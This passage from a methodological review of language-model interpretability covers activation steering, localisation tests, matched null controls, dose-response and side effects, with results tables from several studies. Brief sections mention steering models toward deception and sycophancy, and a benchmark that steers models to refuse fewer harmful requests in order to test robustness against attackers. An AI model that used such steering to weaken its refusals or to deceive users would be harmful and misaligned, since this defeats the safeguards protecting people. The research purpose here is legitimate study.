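| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.677 |
| 1 | 0.264 | 0.572 |

Steering clearly missed the target. Both b and the number in the other column fall by a little under a fifth at half the dose and by about 31% at the full dose. A vector that shrank all the model's responses would produce the same pattern without releasing any causal knowledge. This makes it doubtful that the fall in b is, as Xun interprets it, movement in the right direction that levels off too early. Two doses are also too few to show that the effect levels off.

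This is a single study of one very small model on an artificial task, and preregistration does not make its results more general. The transplant result comes from the 48 of 608 screened worlds that met the eligibility rules. Xun scored the transplant by the share of the shift it restored and the steering by the value of b, so it is unclear whether the transplant would have passed the test that steering failed. The two interventions also differ in how much they change, since the transplant gives each token its own new activation while the steering vector is an average over tokens. Xun therefore limits the negative claim to linear steering at one site. Even so, the study is a clear case in which the localisation test succeeded but the most obvious way of using its result failed.

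### From a successful edit to a location

The second inference, from a successful intervention to a location, is common in work on truthfulness. Inference-time intervention (ITI), a steering method from 2023, trains a probe on every attention head to distinguish true answers from false ones. It then selects the heads with the most accurate probes and steers each with its own difference of means. If the model becomes more truthful, that result does not by itself show that those heads encode truthfulness.

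Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this conclusion in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. The score multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, since a model that declined to answer every question would score perfectly on truthfulness alone. They selected 16 heads with ITI and compared them with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Steering the selected heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

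ITI's comparison between selected and random heads is weaker evidence for localisation than it looks, because it mixes the quality of the site with the quality of the edit. ITI uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the steering vectors. A head with a poor probe may therefore also get a noisy vector, and look like a bad site even if a better vector would have worked there. Suppose steering scores 0.6 at the selected heads and 0.3 at random ones, but the best possible edit would score 0.9 at both. The gap of 0.3 then comes from how ITI computes the vectors, and isn't evidence about which heads can control the behaviour.

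A fair comparison gives each site the best edit available there. To approximate it, Wang and Veitch trained an edit that raises the probability of true answers relative to false ones. At each layer it changes the residual stream r as follows:

r := r + (a·o)Wb

Here o is the combined output of the layer's heads and W is the matrix that writes this output into the residual stream. The trained vector b determines what the edit adds at each head, and the trained vector a determines how strongly, depending on the current activations. Setting b to zero everywhere except at the chosen heads confines the edit to them.

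Editing the 16 selected heads this way worked about as well as training the output matrices of all the attention layers. But editing random sets of 16 heads often worked just as well, including the same sets that had failed under ITI. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the edit to the full set of output matrices, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, about a fifth of the model's heads would work, though with only 24 trials the true share could plausibly be from 9% to 40%.

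Even the low end of that range would be more than 90 heads, so a successful edit at one of them can't show that truthfulness is located only there. The other 19 heads are harder to interpret, because a trained edit gives only a lower limit on what the best edit could do. They may be unsuitable, or the training may have failed to find an edit that works. The single-head edits are also less local than they sound, because the restriction applies to b but not to a. An edit that writes through one head can still adjust its strength according to the other 31 heads in the layer.

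### Whether a trained edit installs the behaviour

A natural objection to this experiment is that the edit might have taught the model a new behaviour instead of using an existing mechanism, because it was trained on 6,560 pairs of true and false answers. Success at a random head might then show only that training can make almost any head control truthfulness, and truthfulness in the unmodified model could still depend on the 16 heads that ITI selected.

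The objection is right that Wang and Veitch have not ruled out a special location for truthfulness in the unmodified model, though they sometimes come close to concluding that there is none. But the original inference still fails, because if training can install the behaviour anywhere, a successful trained edit at the selected heads is not evidence of localisation. The same problem affects ROME, which trains the value v\* to produce the desired answer.

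The edit also probably did not install *all* of the behaviour. Editing a single head trains about 4,200 numbers, in a model with 7 billion, and it improved answers to questions outside the training set. The edit can hardly have stored those answers, so it probably made the model use knowledge the model already had. This does not show that the knowledge is stored in the edited head, because the edit may act on mechanisms in later layers.

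The ordinary ITI vector is less open to the objection because it comes from averages of the model's existing activations. Its greater success at the selected heads is some evidence that those heads carry usable information about truth. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions under the trained edits. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows" but not for what it writes, though they caution that their results are not rigorous evidence even for this.

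Other experiments could separate these possibilities better. Ablating the selected heads would test whether the unmodified model depends on them more than on random ones, because removing a head's output cannot teach the model to be truthful. A researcher could also train the same kind of edit to produce an arbitrary new habit, such as ending every answer with a colour name. If random heads learned the habit just as easily, a successful trained edit would mostly reflect how trainable the heads are.

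### When localisation helps steering

None of this means that researchers should choose sites at random. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, give the best case for choosing them carefully. Their method, Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), selects attention heads for behaviours that show up across a whole response, such as writing in verse. It starts with two prompts, one that asks for prose and one that asks for verse, and records the model's response to each. It then runs the prose prompt while patching in one head's output from the verse prompt, and computes

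score = log probability of the verse response − log probability of the prose response

The heads with the highest scores become the sites for steering. Patching every head is slow, so a second version estimates the scores from gradients. A third version sets each head's output to zero instead of patching it.

The experiments covered three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters and three tasks: making a model refuse requests, be less sycophantic, or write in verse. For comparison, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also selected heads with ITI's probes and at random. They combined each selection method with three steering methods, ten doses and twelve shares of heads, from 1% to 100%. A response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency.

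| How the heads were chosen | Average success |
|---|---|
| Patching | 0.40 |
| Gradient estimate of patching | 0.40 |
| Probes | 0.34 |
| At random | 0.27 |
| Setting heads to zero | 0.26 |

Patching beat both probes and random selection. Setting heads to zero did no better than chance, which fits the hint from Fact Forcing. Patching a head with its value from the verse prompt is much like steering it towards verse, but setting it to zero is not. A head can be necessary for distinguishing verse from prose without being a good place to steer the model towards verse.

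These averages include many impractical doses and shares of heads, so they partly measure how well each selection method tolerates poor settings. The results for refusal in Qwen 1.5 14B with difference-of-means steering give a better idea of the benefit. At the best dose, steering 5% of the heads achieved 90% success when patching had chosen them, 68% when they were random and 56% when probes had chosen them. With 10% of the heads, random selection reached 94%, slightly above the 88% for patching. Steering all the heads at a low dose also reached 94%. Choosing heads by patching therefore allowed steering with fewer heads, but did not raise the highest success rate.

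The benefit also depended on the steering method. Across 18 comparisons with probes or random selection, at least one of GCM's three versions was significantly better in 94% with difference-of-means steering, in 78% when steering replaced each head's output with an average, and in 44% with a trained steering method. This agrees with Wang and Veitch's finding that a trained edit can make up for a poorly chosen site. All three percentages somewhat overstate GCM's advantage, because a win by any one version counted.

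Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used the same 50 pairs of prompts to choose the heads, compute the vectors and compare the methods. On new datasets, their best combinations succeeded in 10–30% of cases for sycophancy, 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse. They report no results for random or probe-selected heads on these datasets, so it is unclear how much of the advantage carries over to new prompts. They also acknowledge that steering every head sometimes works equally well. They suggest that localisation may matter more for harder goals, such as controlling several concepts at once, which is plausible but was not tested in their experiments.

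### Choosing an intervention from predicted effects

Even an accurate estimate of what each component does may not lead to the right choice of intervention. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) scores methods separately on how well they predict effects and how good their chosen interventions turn out to be. Each task fixes the available interventions, the rule for choosing among them and the penalty for a bad choice.

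In GPT-2 Small, some attention heads help the model choose the right name when completing a sentence about two people. One task is to find a set of these heads whose ablation lowers the logit difference between the names by a chosen amount, such as 1. The loss is the distance from that target on each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Suppose ablating set A lowers the difference by 1 on every prompt, while ablating set B lowers it by 0 on half the prompts and by 2 on the other half. Both have an average effect of 1, so even perfect predictions of average effects would not distinguish them, but A has a loss of 0 and B has a loss of 1.

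A model that allowed for interactions between groups of heads predicted average effects with about 19% less error than one that simply added up the heads' separate effects. But the interventions selected using it were only 0.1% better, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. Even selecting by the true average effects would have found the best set in only 3 of 30 cases.

In the first test, predicting the loss directly reduced the loss by 22.6% compared with predicting the average effect. However, every option in that test removed at least four heads, and leaving the model alone would have had a lower loss (0.750 against 0.833). Erramilli then ran a second test with a target of 1 and included the option of doing nothing. Predicting the loss directly gave a loss of 0.891, compared with 1.093 for predicting the average and 1.000 for doing nothing. With a target of 0.5, the chosen interventions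 were again worse than doing nothing, by 46%. A method can therefore be good at ranking interventions even when all of them are worse than doing nothing.

The same approach worked on a copying task in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the localisation was unusually careful. Erramilli shortlisted 32 of the model's 784 heads by their attention patterns, ablated each one separately, and kept eight. On new prompts, ablating the eight heads lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 3.45 logits, compared with 0.17 for similar heads in the same layers. This is good evidence that the selected heads contribute to the behaviour, but it does not show which of them to ablate for an effect of a given size. Predicting the loss directly again led to better choices than predicting the average effect (0.870 against 0.955). The task included only prompts on which the model already preferred the right answer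 by a clear margin.

*ObserverBench* also gives an exact condition for when an internal estimate is good enough to guide steering, assuming that the true variable and the estimate are both linear functions of the activations. The estimate must be right at the starting point and must change by the right amount along the directions in which the researcher can steer. Errors in other directions do no harm. For example, suppose the true variable is the first number in the earlier two-number model, and the estimate is the probe that adds the first number to four times the second. If both numbers start at zero and steering changes only the first, the estimate stays exactly right. If steering adds (4, 1), the estimate rises by 8 while the variable rises by 4, so a system that stops when the estimate reaches its target will move the variable only halfway to the target.

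Real models are not linear, but in twelve small transformers the formula built on this condition predicted the final steering error fairly well, with a correlation of 0.95. Erramilli points out that this does not establish control over large models.

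## Showing that an intervention gives control

Changing a behaviour is easier than controlling it. In Erramilli's head-ablation task, for example, every available ablation changed the model's output, but the chosen ones were sometimes worse than leaving the model alone. An intervention gives control over a behaviour if its effect meets four conditions:

1. It goes in the intended direction. Adding the sentiment vector v should make film reviews more favourable, and subtracting it should make them less so.
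2. It grows with the dose over some range in which the output is still usable.
3. It appears on most single inputs, and on inputs that played no part in building or choosing the intervention.
4. It is due to the named variable and not to disturbance in general.

The last condition for control is specificity of cause, which means that the effect depends on the particular vector added and not just on its length. Control does not require specificity of effect, a separate property that an intervention has if it changes the intended outcome and no others. Suppose adding v raises the share of favourable reviews by 20 percentage points. If random vectors of the same length raise it by 18 points, the cause is not specific, even if nothing else about the model changes. If random vectors do nothing, but v also makes the model agree with every false statement it reads, the cause is specific and the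 effect is not. Papers often call an intervention "specific" without saying which of the two properties they tested.

### Dose and response

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next in a story that a model was still writing. One kind was a social event, meaning a change in the relations between characters. They then steered OLMo 3.1 32B along the direction of the social-event probe, with 100 stories per condition, and measured the share of each story's events that were social. Doses are in units of the activations' normal standard deviation along that direction. The table gives changes in percentage points relative to no steering. For the four lower doses, the random column is calculated from the reported differences between the steered and random conditions.

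| Dose | Adding the direction | Subtracting it | Adding a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.4 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| 2 | +1.6 | −2.4 | −1.9 |
| 4 | +5.9 | −5.6 | −2.8 |
| 8 | +3.6 | −13.7 | −3.1 |
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

At the two highest doses, steering worked clearly in both directions. The random direction also had an effect at those doses, so "no steering" is not a sufficient baseline. At dose 16, subtracting looks stronger than adding when compared with no steering (24.4 points versus 17.1), but adding looks stronger when compared with the random direction (23.7 versus 17.8). Jung and colleagues used only one random direction, so it is unclear whether most others would also lower the share.

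The usable range also has an upper end. When Jung and colleagues added the direction at dose 32, seven of the 100 stories contained no recognisable events. Gemma 4 31B seems to have had no usable range. Its probe for the next social event was about as accurate as OLMo's, but in a pilot with 30 stories per condition, steering had no clear effect up to dose 4. At dose 8, adding and subtracting the direction both lowered the share of social events, and most of the stories had degenerated. When adding and subtracting a direction change the outcome in the same way, the likely cause is damage to the model rather than the variable.

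In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found the same rise and fall in a wider survey, which steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from using double spaces to sounding like Marie Curie. The behaviour typically became stronger up to a low or moderate dose and then weaker, while coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout. Someone who tried a single dose could therefore call the same vector a success or a failure, depending on the dose. The distance between the positive and negative examples behind a vector did not predict how well it steered (the correlation was −0.05), so testing several doses still seems necessary.

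Doses are also hard to compare across layers and models, because the residual stream's length varies. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, handles this by reporting a relative dose:

η = length of the added vector / average length of the residual stream at that layer

Adding a vector of length 5 to the stream changes it by 10% of its average length where that average is 50, and by 25% where it is 20.

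### Matched nulls

A researcher building a matched null has to choose a direction and a size, and can be more or less strict about each.

The most lenient null is a random vector of the same length as v. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such a vector will almost certainly be nearly at right angles to v. If v outperforms it, that rules out the possibility that any push of that length would work equally well. A somewhat stricter null draws random vectors that favor the directions in which the model's activations normally vary, since the model may respond more to pushes along those directions.

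An even stricter null is the one from the film-review claim, a vector recomputed from scrambled labels. With paired examples, this means swapping the favourable and unfavourable members of each pair with probability one half, which gives each pair's difference a random sign. For paired data, the terms "label shuffling" and "sign randomisation" both refer to this procedure.

As for size, the stricter alternative to equal length is equal disruption of unrelated outputs, which Sadeghi and Becker also held constant. The usual measure is the KL divergence between the next-word probabilities before (p) and after (q) the intervention, averaged over unrelated prompts:

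KL = sum over all words of p × ln(p/q)

For small interventions, KL grows with the square of the added vector's length. If v causes a KL of 0.1 and a random vector of the same length causes 0.025, the researcher has to double the random vector's length for a fair comparison, so that both cause a KL of 0.1.

Raj applied three of these nulls to Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which is difference-of-means steering computed from pairs of opposite answers. The experiments covered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. The outcome was the probability of the target answer in a choice between two. Across 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and dose, steering moved this probability by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction on new questions. Each combination faced 20 nulls of each kind. Combining the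 results for the four models gives:

| Null | Average effect | Combinations in which CAA beat the null's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction, equal length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Random direction, equal disruption | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |
| Scrambled labels, equal length | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |

CAA's large lead in the averages is less informative than it seems, because scrambling produces any vector and its exact opposite equally often. Even if every scrambled vector steered strongly, their effects towards and away from the behaviour would largely cancel in the average. The last column is more useful because it depends on the spread of the nulls. By that measure, scrambled labels are the hardest null to beat. In Llama 3.1, CAA beat them in only 17 of 32 combinations, so some scrambled vectors steer rather well.

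### Scrambled labels that keep part of the variable

The three-number model from the beginning, where v = (4, −3, 0), shows why. Pairing the first favourable review with the first unfavourable one, and the second with the second, gives the differences (2, −2, −2) and (6, −4, 2). There are only four ways to assign the signs. Two of them give v and −v, and the other two give (2, −1, 2), which has a cosine of 0.73 with v, and its opposite. Every "scrambled" vector in this example therefore points largely along the sentiment direction or largely against it.

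More pairs do not automatically solve this. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, show that the spread of the cosines between scrambled vectors and v is roughly

A = √(average of (dᵢ·u)²) / √(average of |dᵢ|²)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i and u is v scaled to length 1. A measures how much of a typical pair's difference lies along v. The number of pairs cancels out, because averaging more randomly signed differences shrinks the part along v and the rest at the same rate, and rescaling the vector then restores both.

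Luo and colleagues tested a contrastive activation addition (CAA) vector against sycophancy in Qwen3 14B, with 320 nulls of each kind, all at the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. The vector raised the logit difference between the two possible answers by 4.23.

| Null | 95th percentile of effects | Nulls that beat the vector | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
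| Random, within the eight main dimensions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Scrambled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25% |

The vector's average effect passed against the first two nulls but failed against the third, where p was 5/321, or 1.6%, and the preregistered threshold was 1%. But all four scrambled vectors that beat it had cosines above 0.8 with it, so the test was partly comparing the vector with itself. Luo and colleagues still count this as a failure, because the p-value is valid if the two members of each pair were interchangeable under the null hypothesis. They recommend reporting A and the cosines with the result, which requires no further runs of the model.

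The same data count against calling this vector *the* anti-sycophancy direction. Null directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the vector had 73% of its effect on average, and those with a cosine of about 0.7 had 91%. Random directions averaged 26.5%. But subtracting the vector changed the outcome by −3.90, so its effect clearly depends on direction and doesn't come only from disturbing the model.

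To check whether any vector could pass so demanding a test, Luo and colleagues ran a version with 999 nulls of each kind on a vector meant to make a model continue English text in French. It passed in both Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for making text less toxic passed only in DeepSeek. None of these passes held in a sensitivity analysis that slightly relaxed the assumption that the members of a pair are interchangeable.

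### Whether the cause is the named variable

The vector v may reflect the length of the reviews as well as their sentiment, and scrambling the labels removes both differences. If v outperforms vectors computed from scrambled labels, its effect therefore depends on some difference between the groups, but that difference could be length rather than sentiment.

In Luo and colleagues' data, the desired answer always began with "No" and the undesired one with "Yes", so the vector might represent honesty, contradicting the user or just the word "No". To distinguish the first two, they used 64 science facts, each in one prompt where the user was wrong and another where the user was right. An honest model should favour the correct answer in both. When the user was wrong, the vector raised the correct answer's score in both models tested and with both scoring methods. But in three of these four cases,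 it lowered the correct answer's score when the user was right, as a tendency to contradict the user would. If they had tested only prompts where the user was wrong, the vector would have appeared to make the models more honest.

### A direction with an R² of 0.95

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, applied similar controls to models' explanations of their answers. Eftekharizadeh told models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In the three main models, this raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models then had to explain their answers, they rarely mentioned the expert. The experiment tested whether the computation behind the explanation still depends on which option the expert named.

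The effect of an intervention, Δ, is the resulting change in the first word of the explanation, on a scale where 1 is the change from actually rewriting the prompt so that the expert names another option. The quantity that counts as evidence is

specificity = Δ(tested direction) − Δ(null direction)

In Llama 3.2 3B, a fitted model of the expert's choice predicted how the activations changed when the expert named a different option, with an R² of 0.95 on questions not used in the fit. Removing the corresponding direction gave a small but statistically clear Δ of 0.0028. In all three repetitions, this effect was larger than that of removing random directions that followed the natural variation of the activations. A paper that used only this control could have reported that the effect was specific to the fitted direction.

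Eftekharizadeh then built a null by scrambling the option labels and fitting a direction by the same procedure. Removing this direction instead reproduced 61–76% of the effect. The preregistered rule required the null's share to be reliably below 50%, so the result failed. Subtracting the null leaves about 0.001, or a tenth of a percent of the effect of rewriting the prompt.

The scrambled direction is also an imperfect null. Eftekharizadeh points out that scrambling changes which pairs of options occur together in the fit, and Luo and colleagues' result suggests that the scrambled direction may still point partly along the tested one. The 61–76% is therefore not an exact measure of the share of the effect that is unrelated to the expert's choice.

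Patching needs the same kind of control. When Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, the output moved by 0.194. Copying them from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which option the expert had named there. With better-matched prompts, the difference between the two sources was −0.002, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

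### The size of the edit that was made

Removing two directions of equal length from an activation can produce edits of different sizes. Removing a direction v of length 1 from an activation h subtracts the part of h that lies along v, so the size of the edit is |h·v|. If h is (6, 2, 1), removing the direction (1, 0, 0) is an edit of size 6, and removing (0, 0, 1) is an edit of size 1. Steering by adding a fixed vector avoids this problem, because the size of the edit is always the vector's length times the dose.

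Eftekharizadeh measured the size of the edits after the experiment. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the scrambled direction made an edit 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the tested one, so a larger edit does not explain why the scrambled direction did so well. The measurements cast doubt on the study's only positive result, which came from Llama 3.2 1B. That intervention patched along the tested direction from a run in which the expert had named another option. The effect was tiny (0.0005) but beat both kinds of null and met all the preregistered criteria. However, the tested edits were roughly three times as large as those for scrambled directions and twelve times as large as those for random ones, which may fully explain the effect. Eftekharizadeh reports both the pass and this problem without changing the criteria afterwards, which seems right.

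### Why a failed control justifies only "not established"

According to Eftekharizadeh, the Llama 3.2 3B result does not show that the explanation is independent of the expert's choice. The model might carry the information along another direction, at another site or in a form that no single direction captures. The same limitation applies to Xun's null results.

A precise null result can rule out more, but only about the intervention itself. In Qwen3 1.7B, removing the tested direction gave a Δ of 0.0000, with an interval from −0.0029 to 0.0030. That is good evidence that this particular edit has almost no effect on the first word of the explanation.

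When the interval is wide, a failure does not show that the intervention is ineffective. Luo and colleagues recommend that researchers first measure what their test can detect by planting directions with a known alignment to the gradient of the behaviour score. The gradient is the direction in which a small push changes the score fastest. In their own audit, a planted direction beat the 95th percentile of all three nulls when its alignment was 0.20 but not when it was 0.15. The real vector had an alignment of 0.154. A test with that pass rule could easily miss a vector as good as the real one, so a failure would be only weak evidence that the vector is ineffective.

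To claim control, a researcher needs a passed test, comparable edits, and a contrast that isolates the named variable. A failed test counts against the claim only if the researcher can show that the test would have detected an effect large enough to matter.

### Single inputs and new inputs

An intervention can raise the probability of the target answer on average and still lower it on some inputs. If steering raises that probability by 0.30 on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 0.15 on the other 40%, the average gain is 0.12, close to the average in Raj's experiments. Steering that makes the target answer less likely on 40% of inputs gives weak control at best.

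Early work on steering vectors found many cases where they failed to give control. Bas and Novak cite *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), which found that many behaviours could not be steered at any layer or dose, and that some vectors had the opposite of the intended effect. Incidental biases in the data explained a substantial part of how well steering worked on a given input. Luo and colleagues cite *Steering off Course* (2025) as evidence that results vary across models and steering methods.

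The problem persists in newer models. Luo and colleagues required their sycophancy vector to beat the nulls on both its average result and its seventh-worst result out of 128. The average was +4.23, but the seventh-worst result was −1.5, so at least seven items moved substantially the wrong way. On the seventh-worst result, the vector did not beat any of the three kinds of null. Luo and colleagues say they do not know how sensitive this part of the test is, although the French vectors passed it.

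New inputs of the same kind are often less of a problem, provided that the researcher freezes the intervention before testing it. Raj chose layers and doses on one set of questions and tested them on another. The average gain was 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second, and combinations of layer and dose that ranked high on one set tended to rank high on the other (rank correlation 0.945). Weak effects are less dependable. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing Eftekharizadeh's direction had a statistically clear effect of 0.0018 on the data used to settle the design, but the effect on the final test was −0.0006, which was indistinguishable from zero.

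Control is harder to achieve on inputs from a different domain. Raj computed sycophancy vectors from questions about either natural language processing or politics and tested them on the other subject. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases but was statistically clear in only nine. Among the nine cases with a clear effect on the original subject, the median vector kept slightly under half of that effect on the other subject.

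Moving from multiple choice to free text caused the most trouble. A judge model rated the steered models' responses from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour:

| Behaviour | Steered away | Not steered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy changed as intended. Raj could lower refusal but not raise it, and hallucination rose slightly whether Raj tried to increase or decrease it. Raj did not check the judge against human raters, so small differences in this table may not be meaningful.

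A claim about what a model writes has to be tested by having people read its output. Luo and colleagues had three human raters grade short free-text answers about the 64 science facts. Steering DeepSeek raised the share of correct answers to mistaken users by 17 points without clearly harming the answers to users who were right. In Qwen, the gain was under 2 points and could have been zero. Yet Qwen had looked better on the logit scores, where it was the only model in which steering improved the score for both kinds of user. An automatic judge's agreement with the human raters was also well below the level Luo and colleagues had required in advance.

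### Behaviour gained and capability lost

The second condition for control mentions a usable range, and Raj gives this a precise form. For each behaviour and direction of steering, the method chooses the dose with the largest gain among those that satisfy

lower 95% limit of the change in accuracy ≥ −ε

on each of three general benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. The budget ε is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. A dose of zero is always allowed, so the method can decide not to steer. Raj then tested each chosen dose again on new questions for both the behaviour and the benchmarks.

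| Budget | Cases with a nonzero dose, of 56 | Of those, passed both tests on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the strictest budget for lost accuracy, leaving the model unsteered was usually the best option. When the model was steered, its behaviour changed as intended on new questions in 23 of 24 cases, but only nine stayed within the budget. Raj acknowledges that some of the failures to stay within it may be statistical. With 1,172 to 1,500 questions per benchmark, the lower limit of the estimated change in accuracy can fall below −1 point even if the true accuracy has hardly changed.

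The guarantee also covers only the benchmarks in the constraint. At the 3-point budget, accuracy on 64 grade-school maths problems fell by about 10 points on average, though the decline was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. Anyone who claims that a vector steers "without loss of capability" therefore needs to say which capabilities they tested.

### Steering compared with prompting

A researcher can also get a more favourable review by prompting the model for one. Comparing steering with prompting shows how useful steering is, but a direction can still have a specific causal effect on sentiment even if prompting works better.

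Bas and Novak compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4.1 scoring how strongly each response showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering can bring out dispositions the model already has, but is poor at supplying the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. This is plausible but not well established. When they varied the steering dose, character types reached some of the highest peaks and personality traits reached lower ones, which is hard to reconcile with the table. Steering also produced much lower-quality responses than prompting. Average relevance was 44 out of 100, against 79 and 82 for two prompted models, and coherence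 was 49, against about 88.

Other comparisons have favoured prompting. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) found that interventions based on interpretability methods often made the output less coherent and did worse than simple prompts. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods on two Gemma 2 models, found that prompting beat all the other methods it tested and that sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler baselines.

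The autoencoders performed poorly partly because researchers chose latents by the texts that activate them, much as they choose steering directions by the accuracy of a probe. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, distinguish latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that promote it in the output, and report that few latents do both well. Discarding latents with little influence on the output made steering two to three times as effective, close to methods trained on labelled examples.

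## Side effects and how to count them

A steering vector can outperform every matched null on film reviews and still make the model worse at arithmetic. Matched nulls test whether the effect is specific to that vector, so a separate check is needed to find out what else the vector changes. A side effect is a change the researcher didn't intend, so researchers have to state the intended change before they can count side effects.

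An intention settles which outputs should change and which should stay the same. Outside the target itself, a side effect is a change where the intention calls for none, or no change where one should follow from the target. With a vector meant to make film reviews more favourable, this can happen in three ways:

- **Loss of general ability.** The model makes more mistakes in arithmetic or writes broken sentences.
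- **Change in a related behaviour.** The model also starts to agree with users' false claims.
- **Missing consequence.** The review now praises the film but still gives it two stars out of five.

The two stars count as a side effect even though the rating didn't change. The rating and the text agreed before the intervention and contradict each other after it, so the intervention caused the contradiction.

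*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) makes similar distinctions for safety. It tests whether steering preserves unrelated abilities, whether the model still refuses harmful requests, and whether it stays safe when users write prompts designed to get around its refusals. A model could refuse ordinary harmful requests but comply with the adversarial ones.

### The Eiffel Tower and the nearest river

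Suppose a researcher edits a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then asks it which river is nearest to the tower. The model answered "the Seine" before the edit and answers "the Tiber" after it. The new answer could be damage or a correct consequence of the edit, because "put the tower in Rome" can mean at least three things.

| Question | Change one answer only | The tower moved last year | The tower always stood in Rome |
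|---|---|---|---|
| Which city is the tower in? | Rome | Rome | Rome |
| Which river is nearest to it? | Seine | Tiber | Tiber |
| Which city was it in in 1900? | Paris | Paris | Rome |
| Which city is the Louvre in? | Paris | Paris | Paris |

If the researcher wants to change only one answer, perhaps to study how the model stores it, "the Tiber" is a side effect. Under the other two intentions, "the Tiber" is correct, and "the Seine" would mean that a consequence of the edit is missing. Someone updating a model after a real event nearly always wants the consequences too.

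Some questions have no clear answer even when the intended edit is stated precisely. For example, we don't know what Paris would have built for the World's Fair of 1889 if the Eiffel Tower had always stood in Rome. The researcher can leave such questions out, but must choose which to exclude and write down the expected answers to the rest before looking at the edited model's outputs. Otherwise, the researcher can easily describe every changed answer as a consequence of the new fact and every unchanged one as evidence that the edit was precise.

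### Net gain and the two collateral rates

Even with a clear answer key, a single accuracy figure can miss a lot of damage. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an intervention changes the wording or content of 200 of its answers.

| | Right before | Wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 600 | 400 |
| Touched by the intervention | 80 | 120 |
| Switched between right and wrong | 32 broken | 60 corrected |

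Accuracy rises from 60% to 62.8%, a net gain of 28 answers. An intervention that corrected 28 answers and broke none would have the same net gain, and most people would much prefer it.

The collateral rate is the share of previously correct outputs that an intervention makes wrong. Here it is 32/600, or 5.3%, which estimates how often someone who used to get a right answer will now get a wrong one. Among only the correct outputs that the intervention acted on, the rate is 32/80, or 40%, which describes how dangerous the intervention is when it acts on a right answer. A researcher can lower the first rate by making the intervention act less often, without making it any safer when it does act, so both rates are worth reporting.

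The net gain also depends on how accurate the model already is. This intervention corrects 15% of wrong answers and breaks 5.3% of right ones. On easier questions, where the model gets 900 of 1,000 right, it would correct 15 answers and break 48 at the same rates, for a net loss of 33. At these rates, the intervention does net harm once the model's accuracy is above about 74%. A gain on a hard benchmark is therefore poor evidence that the intervention will help on the easier questions people may ask.

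The intervention may not have caused all of the broken answers. A model that samples its words at random will get some questions right on one run and wrong on the next. If rerunning the unmodified model breaks 20 answers and corrects 20, the intervention broke only about 12 of the 32. The net gain is still 28, because the random changes cancel, but both collateral rates fall by more than half. To estimate those rates properly, the researcher needs to rerun the unmodified model as a baseline.

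### Side effects of steering for safety

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) measured what else changes when researchers steer a model's safety behaviour. It used 18 datasets and three main models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The main experiments steered towards five goals: fewer refusals of harmful requests, fewer answers that conflict with a supplied text, fewer unsupported factual claims, less explicit bias and less implicit bias. An attacker would want fewer refusals, and the study included that goal to test robustness.

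Siu and colleagues compared five steering methods:

- DIM removes a difference-of-means direction throughout the model.
- ACE removes such a direction at one layer, then restores a baseline amount of it.
- CAA is the kind of difference-of-means steering that Raj tested.
- PCA adds the main direction in which the activations vary.
- LAT does something similar with the differences between random pairs of activations, and adds directions at several layers.

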